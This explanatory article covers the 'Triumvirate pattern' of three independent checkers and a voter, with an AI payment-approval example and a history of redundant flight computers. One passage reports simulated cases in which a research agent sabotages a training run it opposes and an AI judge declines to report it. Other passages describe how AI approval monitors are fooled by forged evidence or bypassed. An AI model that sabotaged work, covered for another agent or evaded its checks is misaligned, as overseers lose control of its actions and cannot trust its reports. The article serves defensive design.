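# The Triumvirate pattern: combining independent checkers against error and tampering

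## What the Triumvirate pattern is

The Triumvirate pattern is a way of deciding whether to trust an output. Three separately built checkers examine the output, and a simple rule combines their verdicts into one decision, so that no single failure, accidental or deliberate, determines the result. A checker can be a program, an AI model, a sensor or a person. The idea comes from fault-tolerant computing, which keeps machines working correctly when some of their parts fail. Designers now apply the pattern to AI systems whose outputs may be wrong or manipulated.

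Suppose a company lets an AI agent handle its supplier invoices. When an invoice arrives by e-mail, the agent drafts a payment instruction that specifies an amount and a bank account. Three checkers from different sources review the draft before any money moves. A language model from one vendor compares it with the invoice. A model from another vendor compares it with the company's record of the supplier's bank details. A conventional program without AI looks up the amount and the account on the supplier's portal. Each checker returns "approve" or "block", and the payment goes out if at least two approve. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) uses a very similar payment case to study how such checkers fail.

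### The parts and the conditions

The agent that drafts the payment is the producer, the component that counts the verdicts is the voter, and the payment is the action. Human institutions have long kept such roles apart. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) compares this to accounting, where companies send their financial reports to an independent auditor because the people who prepared them are badly placed to certify them. An agent trying to finish a task is in a similar position when it must also judge whether the task is done. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) goes further and separates the powers to propose, decide on and issue an action. It does so because a language model can invent facts or drift from its objective, and no component should be able to turn that error into an action alone.

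Besides three checkers and a voter, the pattern requires the checkers to work independently, and running them on different machines is not enough to ensure this. If the second checker can see that the first one approved, its own approval carries less information, because it may have simply followed the first. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes similar precautions among humans: peer reviewers judge manuscripts without knowing the authors' names, and intelligence agencies divide up secrets to limit the damage one compromised person can do. There is some evidence that AI reviewers influence one another. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports that models that read one another's reviews of conference papers moved closer to each other without matching human ratings any better.

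The software developer Tim Trailor has published a small working example of the remedy. Three models from different vendors receive the same design document or code change, and each writes its position to a file that the others can't yet see. Each position must end in a verdict of approve, request changes or block. The program reveals the files once all three are finished. If the verdicts match, the process stops, and the agreement is some evidence for the verdict because no model could anchor on another's answer.

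The voter should be simple enough that a person can check all of it. Three approve-or-block verdicts have only eight possible combinations, and a person can test them all in a minute. Under a two-out-of-three rule, four of them release the payment: the one with three approvals and the three with a single block. The voter also receives only the verdicts, not the invoice, so a persuasive sentence in an e-mail can't influence it directly.

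The pattern only helps if the agent cannot bypass the voter. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues for treating the language model as an untrusted component that may only propose actions, and for sending every security-relevant operation through a small non-AI component that permits or refuses it. In the payment case, an agent that holds the bank password could pay without the checkers' approval. The checkers must also judge the same payment that the bank receives. Otherwise, the agent could show each checker a different draft and collect three genuine approvals, none of them for the payment it sends. Zanolini's design prevents this with a gateway that takes a single copy of the proposed action and forwards that copy to every checker.

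### Why two can disagree but three can decide

An old piece of advice to sailors is "Never go to sea with two chronometers; take one or three." A chronometer is a clock accurate enough to keep the time of a reference meridian, such as Greenwich, through a long voyage. Navigators find the ship's longitude by comparing that time with local time, which they determine from the sun. The Earth turns through one minute of arc every four seconds, so at the equator an 80-second clock error puts the calculated position off by 20 nautical miles.

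Suppose a ship carries two chronometers, and one reads 12:00:00 while the other reads 12:01:20. The navigator knows that at least one is wrong, which a single clock could not have revealed, but can't tell from the readings whether the first is slow or the second is fast. A third clock reads 12:00:02. If at most one of the three is badly off, the two that nearly agree must be sound, because if either were badly off, both would be. In engineering terms, two clocks provide error detection and three provide error correction.

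That argument depends on at most one clock being wrong. If two clocks have gone wrong in the same way, the navigator will reject the good one and be more confident than before, despite having the wrong time.

A pair of checkers can still be useful if there is a rule for handling disagreements. One rule is to stop and ask a person, which works for a payment that can wait until the afternoon but not for a flight computer that must steer immediately. Another is to decide beforehand which checker wins. Brooks quotes the chronometer saying in *The Mythical Man-Month*, his book on managing software projects, to argue that a team describing one system in both prose and formal notation must name one description the standard and label the other as derived from it. The team can then use the second description to spot discrepancies, but never to overrule the first. *Business leaders are using AI to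 cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that some business leaders have one AI check another's work. This is also a pair of checkers, so someone has to decide what happens when the second model flags a problem.

Three checkers always produce a majority when there are two possible verdicts, but Trailor's models choose among three verdicts, so each can pick a different one. If that happens, the procedure forces another round in which each model sees the others' positions. A more cautious design would abstain, either by giving no answer or by passing the case to a person.

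It is doubtful that the navy ever followed the chronometer rule. Brooks calls the saying "an ancient adage" and gives no source. In *‘A Place for Managing Government Chronometers’*, Ishibashi (2013) reconstructed how the Royal Navy supplied its ships in the early nineteenth century, and the practice seems to differ from the rule. A printed order form of 1829 provided a ship's captain with "a Chronometer". Most routine voyages carried a few. Expeditions took far more. John Ross went to the Arctic with thirteen in 1818, and an expedition to fix the position of Madeira used fifteen in 1822. The saying's logic holds regardless of its age, and the navy's records also illustrate how several clocks could go wrong together.

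William Cox, who looked after chronometers in Plymouth for the maker Arnold, complained in 1825 that the jolting journey from Greenwich had left none of the instruments fit for immediate use. Cox had a reason to press the point, because he was asking the navy to open a depot in Plymouth and put him in charge of it. Still, three chronometers carried in the same cart are exposed to the same jolting. They might well have come from the same workshop too, since Arnold's firm had made over 70 per cent of the navy's chronometers up to 1821. When several units fail together from one cause, such as a shared journey, supplier, bug or power source, engineers call it a common-mode failure.

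The name on a chronometer's dial could mislead people about who made it. In 1833, a rival complained about a prize-winning clock entered under the name Webster in the Royal Observatory's annual contest for chronometer makers. The Astronomer Royal had it opened and found another maker's name, "Frodsham", inside. Similarly, a company that buys checking services from three vendors today could find that all three run on the same underlying model.

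### Copies, different designs and layers

People use "redundancy" for at least three arrangements that guard against different things, and it is easy to set up one while believing it provides the protection of another.

Identical copies protect against breakdown but not against a mistake in their shared design. In classic triple modular redundancy, three identical circuits do the same computation, and a voter passes on the answer that at least two of them give. If one circuit burns out, the other two still determine the result. But if the payment checker misreads "1.250" on a German invoice as one and a quarter instead of 1,250, three copies of it will make the same mistake, and the voter will pass on the wrong answer.

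A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so asking it repeatedly can look like consulting several independent checkers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) distinguishes self-consistency, in which one model answers a question many times, from cross-model consensus, in which several independently trained models each answer once. Both procedures select the most common answer. Asking one model repeatedly can correct a random error, but not one that the model makes on most tries. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) concludes that a reviewer needs a different task or independent information, and sometimes a different implementation.

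Using checkers with different designs guards against shared mistakes. Engineers call this design diversity. Its best-known software form is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and compare the outputs to find any program that disagrees with the others. The protection depends on how much the checkers differ. If two models from different developers learned to read German invoices from the same faulty examples, they give no more protection against the resulting errors than two copies of one model.

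The pattern catalogue of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, has an entry for each of these arrangements but mixes them up in places. Its *Homogeneous Redundancy* entry describes identical components whose results the system accepts only when they agree, while a person reviews the rest. The entry recommends this both for AI components that behave unpredictably and for hardware that produces malicious data. It makes sense for malicious hardware, provided the tampering has reached only one unit. It is much weaker for unpredictable AI, because two identical models looking at the same street scene will tend to make the same mistake, and the system will accept it because they agree. One of the entry's examples is Tesla's driving computer, in which two AI chips decide by consensus. Comparing the two can reveal that a chip has failed, but not which one. The paper behind the catalogue, *Responsible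 AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), confusingly likens these identical components to N-version programming, which relies on the versions being different.

CSIRO's *Multi-Model Decision-Maker* is closer to the Triumvirate pattern. Different models perform the same task, and the designer chooses whether to take the majority result, accept only identical results, or have a person review all the outputs and decide. CSIRO lists one drawback, which is that development effort grows with the number of models. The entry also covers using different models in different regions or conditions, but this provides no check because only one model handles each case.

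Defence in depth is a different arrangement, which layers several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. For the payment, these might be a mail filter that discards forged invoices, a spending limit on the agent and the bank's own fraud screening. Each layer can stop the payment alone, and no other layer can overrule it. In a two-out-of-three vote, two checkers can overrule the third, so a fraud can get through after two failures, where three layers would all have to fail. The drawback of layers is that one false alarm at any of them blocks an honest payment. Zanolini places the rule that everyone must approve at the far end of the scale, as the safest rule but also the one that blocks the most good actions. The two arrangements can be combined by using a trio of checkers with a voter as one layer among several.

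### Error and tampering

Suppose each of the three payment checkers wrongly approves one bad payment in a hundred, independently of the others. Two or more of them will then approve the same bad payment only about three times in ten thousand. This is a large improvement for accidental errors, such as a mistyped account number, because they aren't designed to exploit cases that two checkers miss.

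An attacker does have that interest. The attacker looks for the three cases in ten thousand and, having found one, can send it again next week. Zanolini assumes the attacker knows which checkers are in use and what rule combines them, and writes the input afterwards. Such an attacker in effect chooses which of the checkers within reach will fail, so an average error rate measured on ordinary payments gives very little idea of how the arrangement will hold up against such an attacker.

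The attacker may not even need a rare case. Suppose all three checkers are excellent models from competing vendors, but they all verify the payment by reading the same invoice e-mail. If someone forges that e-mail and puts in their own account number, every checker finds that the payment matches the invoice and approves it. Zanolini calls such checkers "one monitor counted three times". Design diversity helps against shared mistakes, but it does not help here. Weaker checkers that read separate records would have done better, because the forgery fools only the one that reads the e-mail, while the company's own vendor record and the supplier's portal still show the old account. In Zanolini's experiments, every reliable way of fooling a checker into approving a fraud came through a source of evidence and reached only the checkers that read that source. Zanolini therefore advises basing the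 approval rule on the number of sources that support a payment rather than the number of checkers that approve it.

Accountants have long followed this advice by verifying changed bank details independently and matching each invoice against the purchase order and the delivery record, and Zanolini claims no credit for the principle. Oddly, AI designs rarely use it. In all but one of the published designs Zanolini reviewed, every checker could see the same evidence.

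In the forged e-mail case, the checkers ran as their makers intended, with no break-in, but still returned the wrong verdict. Zanolini calls such a checker "fooled". A compromised checker is controlled by the attacker, who can make it return any verdict regardless of the evidence. Security patches and locked-down servers help against compromise, but they don't stop a checker from accepting a forged document. Attackers can also target the voter or the channel that carries the verdicts, and taking over either one lets them decide the outcome without any checker failing.

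An attacker can also tamper with the payment file to get a legitimate payment blocked. For example, a fake security notice saying that the supplier is under investigation might mislead a model into rejecting the payment. Reliability engineers would call this a false alarm and the approved fraud a miss. A rule that makes misses harder to cause, such as requiring all three checkers to approve, makes false alarms easier to cause, because the attacker then has to mislead only one checker.

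Tampering can also come from inside the system. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* recounts simulated cases from the AI company Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed. An AI judge reviewed the record of the agent's actions and declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection. No one had fooled or hijacked the judge. It was a second model with the same disposition as the agent, so it was a poor check on that agent even if it would have caught many ordinary mistakes.

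Some frauds can get past any arrangement of this sort, because checkers that compare a payment with the records can establish only that the two are consistent. If a criminal has taken over the account of the employee who ordered the goods, the order, the invoice and the bank details may all match, and three sound, independent checkers will correctly report that they do.

### The name and its relatives

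"Triumvirate pattern" is not a standard name. Engineers speak of triple modular redundancy or N-version programming, and AI researchers speak of juries, panels of judges or cross-model consensus. Several products come close to the idea, and one has nearly the same name. Pkg Stats' package listing *Triumvirate* describes a code-review tool that sends a codebase to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and reports which findings more than one of them made. The tool has three checkers of separate origin but takes no vote on the code, so the developer reads the report and decides. Mozilla.ai's *The Star Chamber* describes a tool that also sends code to several vendors' models and groups their comments by agreement.

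Perplexity, an AI search company, uses a language model instead of a vote to combine answers in its product Model Council. As Thomson Reuters describes it, three models answer each query and a fourth, the chair, writes a single reply from their answers. This can produce a more readable result than a vote, and disagreement among the three gives the user a reason to take more care. But because the chair is a language model reading free text, it can misjudge the answers or fall for a persuasive one. Nobody can test it by checking eight rows of a table, as they could with a vote among three yes-or-no checkers.

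Some designs named for the number three do not use voting. The "Trinity" architecture in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* restricts which tools an agent may use, where information may flow, and what untrusted input may influence. The "tripartite model" in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* separates the powers to propose, decide and issue. Either design could include three checkers at the point of decision, but neither has three units judging the same output.

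## How voting computers were built and how they failed

Majority voting entered computing as a way to cope with unreliable hardware. Early computers ran on thousands of vacuum tubes, and a single misfiring tube could spoil a calculation. In January 1952, the mathematician John von Neumann gave five lectures in California on how to build a reliable machine from parts that sometimes fail. The lectures appeared in print in 1956.

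### The arithmetic of a majority

Even rare errors ruin a long calculation if nothing corrects them, as von Neumann showed in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952). For example, suppose a memory circuit that should keep pulsing once switched on makes an error in a small fraction of its cycles. After enough cycles, it is as likely to be off as on, whether or not anyone switched it on.

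The remedy was to feed the same data to three copies of the machine and send their results to a voter, which von Neumann called a "majority organ". Suppose each copy gives a wrong result with probability η, independently of the others. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3η²(1 − η) and all three with probability η³, so the majority is wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. If η is 1 per cent, the majority is wrong about three times in ten thousand, as in the payment example.

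The majority organ can fail too. If it does so with probability ε, the error in the final output is

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If the voter's failure probability ε is 0.1 per cent, the total failure probability is about 0.13 per cent, and most of that comes from the voter. A machine with a single output cannot be more reliable than the last component before that output, however many copies feed into that component.

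Von Neumann then considered repeated voting, in which each vote takes the results of earlier votes as its inputs. If ε is below one in six, the error rate settles slightly above ε. With a majority organ that fails 8 per cent of the time, for instance, it settles at around 10 per cent. If ε is one in six or more, the output's error rate approaches that of a coin toss. These figures hold only where the three inputs should be identical. Where the inputs may properly differ, a vote can't suppress their errors, and the output's error rate can be as high as ε + 3η. A construction that works for any circuit therefore needs parts with an error rate below 0.73 per cent.

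The construction also roughly triples the hardware for every step of the calculation, so 160 steps would take about 2 × 10⁷⁶ components, which von Neumann compared to the number of electrons in the universe. Another method needs fewer components. It carries each signal on a thick bundle of wires and reads it as "yes" if at least 93 per cent of them are active and "no" if at most 7 per cent are. A machine with 2,500 tubes would need about 14,000 copies of everything to run for eight hours between errors. A quarter more copies would make it 1,600 times more reliable.

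Gains that steep depend on the parts failing independently. Von Neumann wrote that malfunctions actually depend on one another and on the state of the machine, but he assumed independence to keep the mathematics manageable. Engineers have continued to make this assumption, although it became harder to justify once their machines began to run software.

A decade later, *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (Lyons and Vanderkulk, 1962) addressed the problem in space and military computers that nobody could repair in use. A typical job might require a 95 per cent chance of running for a hundred hours without failure, but an ordinary computer ran for only about that long before failing. Without redundancy, every component would have had to last roughly twenty times longer.

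If one unit survives the mission with probability R, a two-out-of-three arrangement with a perfect voter survives with probability 3R² − 2R³. When R is 0.9, this gives 0.972. When R is 0.5, triplication changes nothing, and below that it lowers the chance of survival, because two broken units are then more likely than two working ones. On a long mission, this rules out flying three whole computers with one vote at the end. If the mission lasts as long as a computer's mean time to failure, one computer has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving, while three with a single vote have about 31 per cent.

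To vote more often, Lyons and Vanderkulk divided the computer into modules, built each in triplicate and put voters between one trio and the next. Two failures are then fatal only if they occur in the same trio. With 60 modules and perfect voters, the survival rate rises from 37 to 95 per cent.

Each trio also has three voters instead of one, so a failed voter does no more damage than a failed module. But voters are also parts that can break. If the voting circuitry for each module is 99.9 per cent reliable, the computer needs 67 modules to reach 95 per cent reliability, which makes it 3.2 times as large as the original. The most reliable design has about 1,000 modules, reaches 98.8 per cent and is six times as large as the original. Beyond that point, adding voters makes the computer less reliable. Reliability peaks when each module is about as likely to fail as the voting circuitry that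 feeds it.

It was harder to decide whether to triplicate parts that serve many others. Every module needs pulses from a clock generator, and giving each module its own voters for those pulses takes a great deal of circuitry. A designer could triplicate the generator and skip the voters, but then one failed generator disables a copy of every module it drives, and the remaining two copies of each must all keep working. By the paper's calculation, a single generator is safer once the operating time exceeds about a fifth of the mean time to failure of the modules it drives. Lyons and Vanderkulk tested this on an IBM 704 by running many simulations of a computer, breaking one component at a time until the whole machine failed. The version that used their rule to decide which shared parts to triplicate outlasted the versions that triplicated all or none of them.

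IBM used the same idea in the computer that guided the Saturn V Moon rocket. Its logic consisted of seven modules in triplicate, with voters between them. If a plain computer had a 10 per cent chance of failing, Lyons and Vanderkulk's formula gives a 2.8 per cent chance for three copies with one vote at the end, and about 0.5 per cent for three copies with a vote after each of the seven modules, ignoring faults in the voters.

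The Saturn computer could use memories in pairs rather than threes because each memory signaled its own errors, so no vote was needed to find the faulty one. According to NASA guidance on spaceborne computers, the computer reads from one memory until an error appears, then switches to the other, and switches back only when that one also produces an error. The pair fails only if both memories have a fault at the same storage location at the same time.

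### Three later designs

The Space Shuttle depended on its computers more than earlier spacecraft had. An Apollo crew could fall back on analogue controls, or bypass the electronics and fire the thrusters directly, but a Shuttle crew had no direct manual control. NASA therefore required the Shuttle to remain fully operational after one failure and to get home safely after a second. Garman (1981) explains in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* why this required four computers: "It takes three to vote", and the system had to be able to vote even after losing one.

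The four Shuttle computers ran identical programs. They exchanged short codes to stay at the same point in the program, which took about 6 per cent of their capacity. They also kept their data identical to the last bit. Unlike the Saturn V, the Shuttle had no voters inside its computers. Sklaroff describes how it compared whole computers at their normal outputs, which let NASA use standard machines instead of paying for special circuits. The actuators that moved the control surfaces received commands from several computers, so correct commands could overpower a faulty one.

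This worked in practice. On the first free flight of the landing tests, one computer lost synchronisation just as the orbiter separated from its carrier aircraft. According to NASA's flight report, the orbiter handled well on the other three computers.

Running the same program on every computer gave no protection against a mistake in that program, and testing couldn't rule one out. The primary software for the first orbital flight took up more than 400,000 words of memory, and two of Chevers's NASA colleagues estimated in *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes* that trying every combination of branches would take more than 10,000 years of computer time. In 1981, a crew was practising an emergency landing in Spain in a simulator when, as *A Space Shuttle Control Incident* recounts, the flight computers "locked up and went catatonic". A faulty jump instruction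 had sent the software into an endless loop.

NASA already had a safeguard against this. A review panel had recommended a backup for the early landing tests, and from 1976 NASA planned to run different software on the fifth computer during orbital flights. Rockwell wrote this software, while IBM wrote the primary software. The backup received the sensor data that the primary computers fetched, so it could track the vehicle without relying on their calculations. If data arrived at an unexpected time, the backup ignored that channel, because a fault in the primary system might have corrupted it. The astronauts decided whether to switch to the backup. They had to do so quickly, because it couldn't track the flight for long without fresh data, and they couldn't switch back afterward.

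The backup was less independent than that description suggests. Mangieri, Garman and Vice (2012), in *Spacecraft Avionics Software development then and now*, point out that it used the same type of computer, data buses, requirements and compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) as the primary system. The main difference was the operating system. The primary one always ran the most urgent task first, interrupting others as needed, while the backup gave each task a fixed time slot. This difference was useful because almost all the remaining errors in the primary software involved timing, and the same coincidence of timing was very unlikely to occur under a fixed schedule.

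A mistake in the shared requirements or shared test data could still affect both systems. To save money, the backup team reused data from the primary system's tests. Chevers reports that in one test case the two systems' results agreed closely but were both wrong. The error would not have had a major effect on a flight, but afterwards the team did more analysis of its own.

Pilots steer Boeing's 777 airliner through electronics. According to FlightGlobal, three flight computers, called channels, receive the pilots' commands over three data buses and return commands for the control surfaces. The channels share one design, but each contains three "lanes" with different microprocessors and separate power supplies. All nine lanes do the same calculation.

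When one lane fails, only that lane shuts down, and its channel continues with the other two. If a second lane in that channel fails, the whole channel shuts down and the other two channels continue without it. The aircraft may fly indefinitely with one of its nine lanes failed, so the airline can repair it when convenient. Since the processors differ, a design flaw in one of them should affect only one lane in each channel, and the other two can outvote it. But Boeing used the same program for all the lanes, translating it with different compilers. This protects against a flaw in one processor or compiler, but not against a mistake in the program or its requirements. Experiments have tested whether writing programs separately helps, and the results were less encouraging than designers had hoped.

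Orion, the spacecraft that carried the Artemis II crew around the Moon in 2026, checks its computers by comparing paired processors instead of taking a majority vote. NASA's *Avionics and Software* describes two main computers with two flight control modules each. Each module has two processors that run the same software and continuously compare results. If the results differ because of a hardware fault or a burst of radiation, the module stops all output. It then restarts, gets the spacecraft's current state from the other modules and rejoins them, all within 22 seconds.

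Engineers call this behaviour "fail-silent". Like the navigator with two chronometers, a module can't determine which of its processors is wrong, but Orion has three more modules available. According to *Artemis II’s Fault-Tolerant Computer* (Logan Kugler, 2026), the spacecraft ranks the modules in a fixed order and uses the output of the first one that hasn't gone silent.

This makes better use of four units than voting does. If two of four voting computers fail and the remaining two disagree, neither can outvote the other. Orion can lose three of its four modules and still have one whose two processors check each other. But Orion needs eight processors, and the design assumes that the two in a pair won't make the same mistake at the same moment. Radiation is unlikely to corrupt both identically, but a bug in their shared software would affect both in the same way.

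For that case, Orion also has a backup computer. Hirsh and Gupta (2023) explain in *Orion Backup Flight Software (BFS)* that a single problem could conceivably bring down all the primary computers at once, so the team made the backup as different from them as possible. It has different hardware, a different operating system and compiler, no shared software libraries, and a separate team of programmers. The Shuttle's backup used the same type of machine and the same compiler as its primary system. Orion's backup also takes over automatically, as Kugler reports in *How NASA built Artemis II's fault-tolerant computer*, so the crew doesn't have to diagnose a failure and find a switch.

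### Failures that redundancy did not stop

The backups on the Shuttle and Orion guard against common-mode failures. *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (Hodson, Loveless and colleagues, 2024) calls these common cause failures and lists an analysis of them among the evidence NASA needs at design reviews. Investigators have documented in-flight failures of this kind.

**Ariane 5 flight 501.** On 4 June 1996, Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight. It carried two inertial reference units, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement. They had identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it, ready to take over if the active unit broke down. The design assumed that the two would not fail together. A vote among copies relies on the same assumption, though these units did not vote.

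In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board traced the rocket's loss to software that converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The code came from Ariane 4, where the value had always stayed within range. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, and the value exceeded the limit. The spare unit raised an error and shut down, and the active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later.

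The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that hadn't happened, and the rocket broke up under the aerodynamic load.

The faulty calculation had no use in flight. It belonged to a routine that aligned the units before lift-off. On Ariane 4, the routine kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the ground crew wouldn't have to restart it after a late pause in the countdown. Ariane 5 didn't need this, but the developers kept the code for commonality with Ariane 4. They had identified seven variables that might overflow and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the processor's workload and partly because they believed those values couldn't grow too large. Nobody checked that belief against Ariane 5's trajectory, which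 the project partners had agreed to leave out of the units' specification. A ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault.

The spare was meant to cover a random hardware failure, such as a broken circuit. The specification required each unit to shut down after any software error, which makes sense if errors come from damaged hardware and a working unit can take over. Here the error came from the design, and the requirement caused what the board called "the switch-off of two still healthy critical units". A third copy would have received the same velocity and shut down too.

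The board recommended that no sensor should ever stop sending its best estimate. Orion's modules deliberately go silent, but for a different reason than Ariane's units did. An Orion module stops when its two processors disagree. Since both run the same program on the same data, a disagreement points to a fault in that module. An Ariane unit stopped because its program encountered a number it couldn't handle, and any other unit running that program would encounter it as well. Orion also has a different computer as a backup for its four modules, while Ariane had no backup beyond its two units.

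The Ariane unit stopped working but still sent something that looked like data. Hodson and colleagues warn against testing a design only for benign failures, in which a unit simply stops working. A worse failure is a Byzantine fault, in which a unit sends different data to different partners.

On 27 November 2008, XL Airways Germany flight 888T, an Airbus A320, took off from Perpignan in France on a check flight at the end of its lease. Three sensors on its fuselage measured the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle becomes too steep, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the aircraft's computers used the sensors to stop the pilots from flying too slowly. The computers compared the three readings and rejected any reading that differed from the other two.

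The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that staff had rinsed the aircraft with water three days earlier without protecting the sensors. Water entered two of them and froze during the flight, leaving both stuck at nearly the same angle. The third still worked, but the computers rejected it because its readings differed from those of the other two.

The crew then slowed the aircraft to check that the low-speed protection would engage. It didn't, because the two stuck sensors still indicated a safe angle. The aircraft stalled and crashed into the Mediterranean, killing all seven people on board. The crew also contributed to the crash by attempting the check at about 3,000 feet instead of the 14,000 feet in the test programme, which left little height for a recovery.

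The comparison was there to remove a single bad sensor, and it would have done so if only one had frozen. But two froze, and the voter accepted their wrong readings because they agreed. That agreement was weak evidence, since the sensors worked on the same principle and had been through the same wash. When an aircraft slows down in level flight, its angle of attack has to increase for the wing to keep carrying the weight, so two readings that stayed still while the speed fell were suspicious. A rule that only compares the sensors with one another can't detect that.

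Columbia was due to make the Shuttle's first orbital flight on 10 April 1981. About 20 minutes before launch, the backup computer failed to synchronise with the four primary computers. According to NASA's history of the flight, the backup couldn't communicate with two of the four, and the Shuttle couldn't launch in that state. People suspected the backup at first, because the primary computers had been running perfectly for almost 30 hours.

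The mistake was in the primary software. When the first of the four computers was switched on, it calculated a start time for its regular tasks, and the others used its schedule. It got the current time from a queue of upcoming tasks, or from the clock if the queue was empty. At that first start the queue should have been empty. But about two years before the flight, programmers had added a shared routine that placed an entry in the queue. A year later, someone lengthened a delay in the routine to solve an unrelated problem. This moved the entry far enough into the future to create a 1 in 67 chance that the computer would treat its calculated start time as already past and postpone nearly all its regular work by one cycle.

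On Columbia, a few tasks kept the original schedule and so ran one cycle earlier than everything else. One of them used two of the four groups of data channels to fetch commands sent from Mission Control. The backup detected data on those two groups at the wrong moment and, as designed, ignored both.

The four primary computers were there to catch a failure in any one of them. They could not catch this error because all four followed the same late schedule and so agreed with each other. The backup exposed it because it ran on a different operating system with its own timing assumptions. Chevers therefore counts the episode as a success for the backup, which detected a genuine error in the primary system. It was also, in effect, a false alarm, since later analysis showed that the mission could have flown safely with the error and that the backup would have corrected itself if the crew had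 needed it.

Tests had missed the fault because most simulations began from a saved state instead of a cold start. Garman writes that one laboratory had apparently encountered it about four months before the flight. Because the odds of the fault occurring were 1 in 67, a second attempt would usually have worked, and it was easy to blame the test equipment. On the launch pad, engineers cured the fault by switching the computers off and on again. They checked the timing, and Columbia launched on 12 April. An IBM analyst worked out the full explanation about eight hours later.

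The connection between the two systems was partly to blame. The primary software had no fixed time slots, so programmers had modified it late in development to make its data arrive on a schedule that the backup could follow. They converted almost all the regular tasks, but the one that fetched commands from Mission Control still ran on its own timing. Meanwhile, the backup had grown from about 12,000 words of memory for the landing tests to almost 100,000 for orbital flight, although its designers had wanted something simple enough to test in every conceivable way. Garman reports that people on the project still argued about whether the backup made the Shuttle more reliable than it would have been if the primary software had matured alone, though almost everyone on the primary side felt more comfortable having it.

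## Deciding which faults and attackers to withstand

Two inertial units were enough for the fault that Ariane 5's designers expected, a broken circuit, but adding more copies would not have helped with the fault that occurred. The right number of checkers therefore depends on what they have to withstand. Designers should decide this and write it down, so that a reviewer can look for cases they left out.

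### Writing the assumptions down

In *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990), Schneider calls a system "t fault tolerant" if it meets its specification whenever no more than t of its components become faulty during a stated period. Many other writers use f instead of t. Schneider sees an advantage in specifying t rather than an average time between failures, because it makes explicit what must hold for the system to work.

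For the payment example, the statement might read as follows. A bad payment is one that goes to an account the supplier doesn't own. At most one of the three checkers gives a wrong verdict on any payment, for whatever reason. The voter and the gateway that copies the draft to the checkers both work correctly. The attacker knows which checkers the company uses and how it combines their verdicts, and can send the company e-mail but can't log in to its servers. Any of these sentences could turn out to be false, and the most useful step is to ask what would make each one false.

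Published threat models for AI agents differ in what they assume can be trusted. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), a security analysis of autonomous agents, trusts the hardware, the operating system and the model's weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training. It therefore excludes attacks that poison the weights. That is reasonable for a study of hostile documents and web pages, but a company couldn't cite it as evidence about a corrupted model. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), which proposes rules for an economy of agents with different owners, lists the honesty of the model's supplier among eight trust assumptions. It also describes what happens when assumptions fail. For example, if the human adjudicators don't act in good faith, the review of misconduct becomes a rubber stamp.

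Five cases cover most of the faults and attacks that a set of checkers can face: a random fault, a design error, a tampered input, a captured checker, and checkers that coordinate. They differ in how many separate things must go wrong before a bad payment passes.

### Random faults and design errors

A random fault might be a corrupted bit in memory, or a language model misreading a digit it usually reads correctly. Under a two-out-of-three rule, such faults can let a bad payment through only if they make two checkers wrongly approve it.

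Faults that stop a unit are easier to withstand than faults that corrupt its answers. Schneider calls a unit "fail-stop" if it halts when it fails and the other units can detect that it has halted. Any answer from such a unit is correct, so f + 1 units are enough to withstand f failures. A crashed payment checker behaves this way if the voter treats silence as a refusal. But a language model that has misread an invoice returns a verdict as fluent as a correct one, so the designer has to assume that a faulty checker can return anything.

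With a design error, nothing has to break. A bad payment passes as soon as one triggers a mistake that two checkers share. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies a standard model of common-cause failure to an AI agent and its auditor, and the arithmetic works equally well for two checkers. Suppose something they share fails with probability γ and makes both miss a bad output. Otherwise, each misses it independently with probability q. The probability that both miss it is

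γ + (1 − γ)q².

If q is 1 per cent and the two checkers share nothing, both miss one bad output in ten thousand. If γ is also 1 per cent, both miss about one in a hundred. Almost all of that comes from the shared part, so making each checker more accurate would barely help.

The designer rarely knows γ, but in this model removing a shared component can never increase it, so listing what the checkers have in common is useful even without numbers. The list might include the underlying model, the prompt, the software that extracts text from invoices, and the machine they run on. The machine belongs there because, as Gernot Heiser, who works on operating systems at UNSW Sydney, explains in *seL4* (2026), if the operating system fails, whether through a random crash or an attack, everything running on it fails too. Heiser cites a public list of vulnerabilities that shows about ten critical exploits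 a year for Linux alone. If three checkers run on one Linux server, a single break-in could therefore compromise all of them, however good each one is.

### Why an attacker changes the calculation

Heiser argues more broadly in *No Safety without (Cyber-)Security!* (2020) that safety engineers traditionally assume faults are random, rare and independent. Those assumptions suit physical parts, but all three fail for software. Heiser made this argument after visiting a car-testing centre whose staff were proud of the safety recalls they had triggered, but said that none of their testing concerned cyber-security.

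The same sequence of events triggers the same software fault again, so these faults aren't random, and an attacker who knows the sequence can cause the fault at will. A common rule of thumb is one to five faults per thousand lines of code, and unusually careful engineering might bring that down to 0.3. A system with several hundred thousand lines therefore contains dozens of faults, and more likely hundreds. An attacker can also use one fault to reach the next, so they aren't independent. In a car, someone who breaks into an outward-facing network can attack the gateway that links it to the critical controls, and then the controls themselves.

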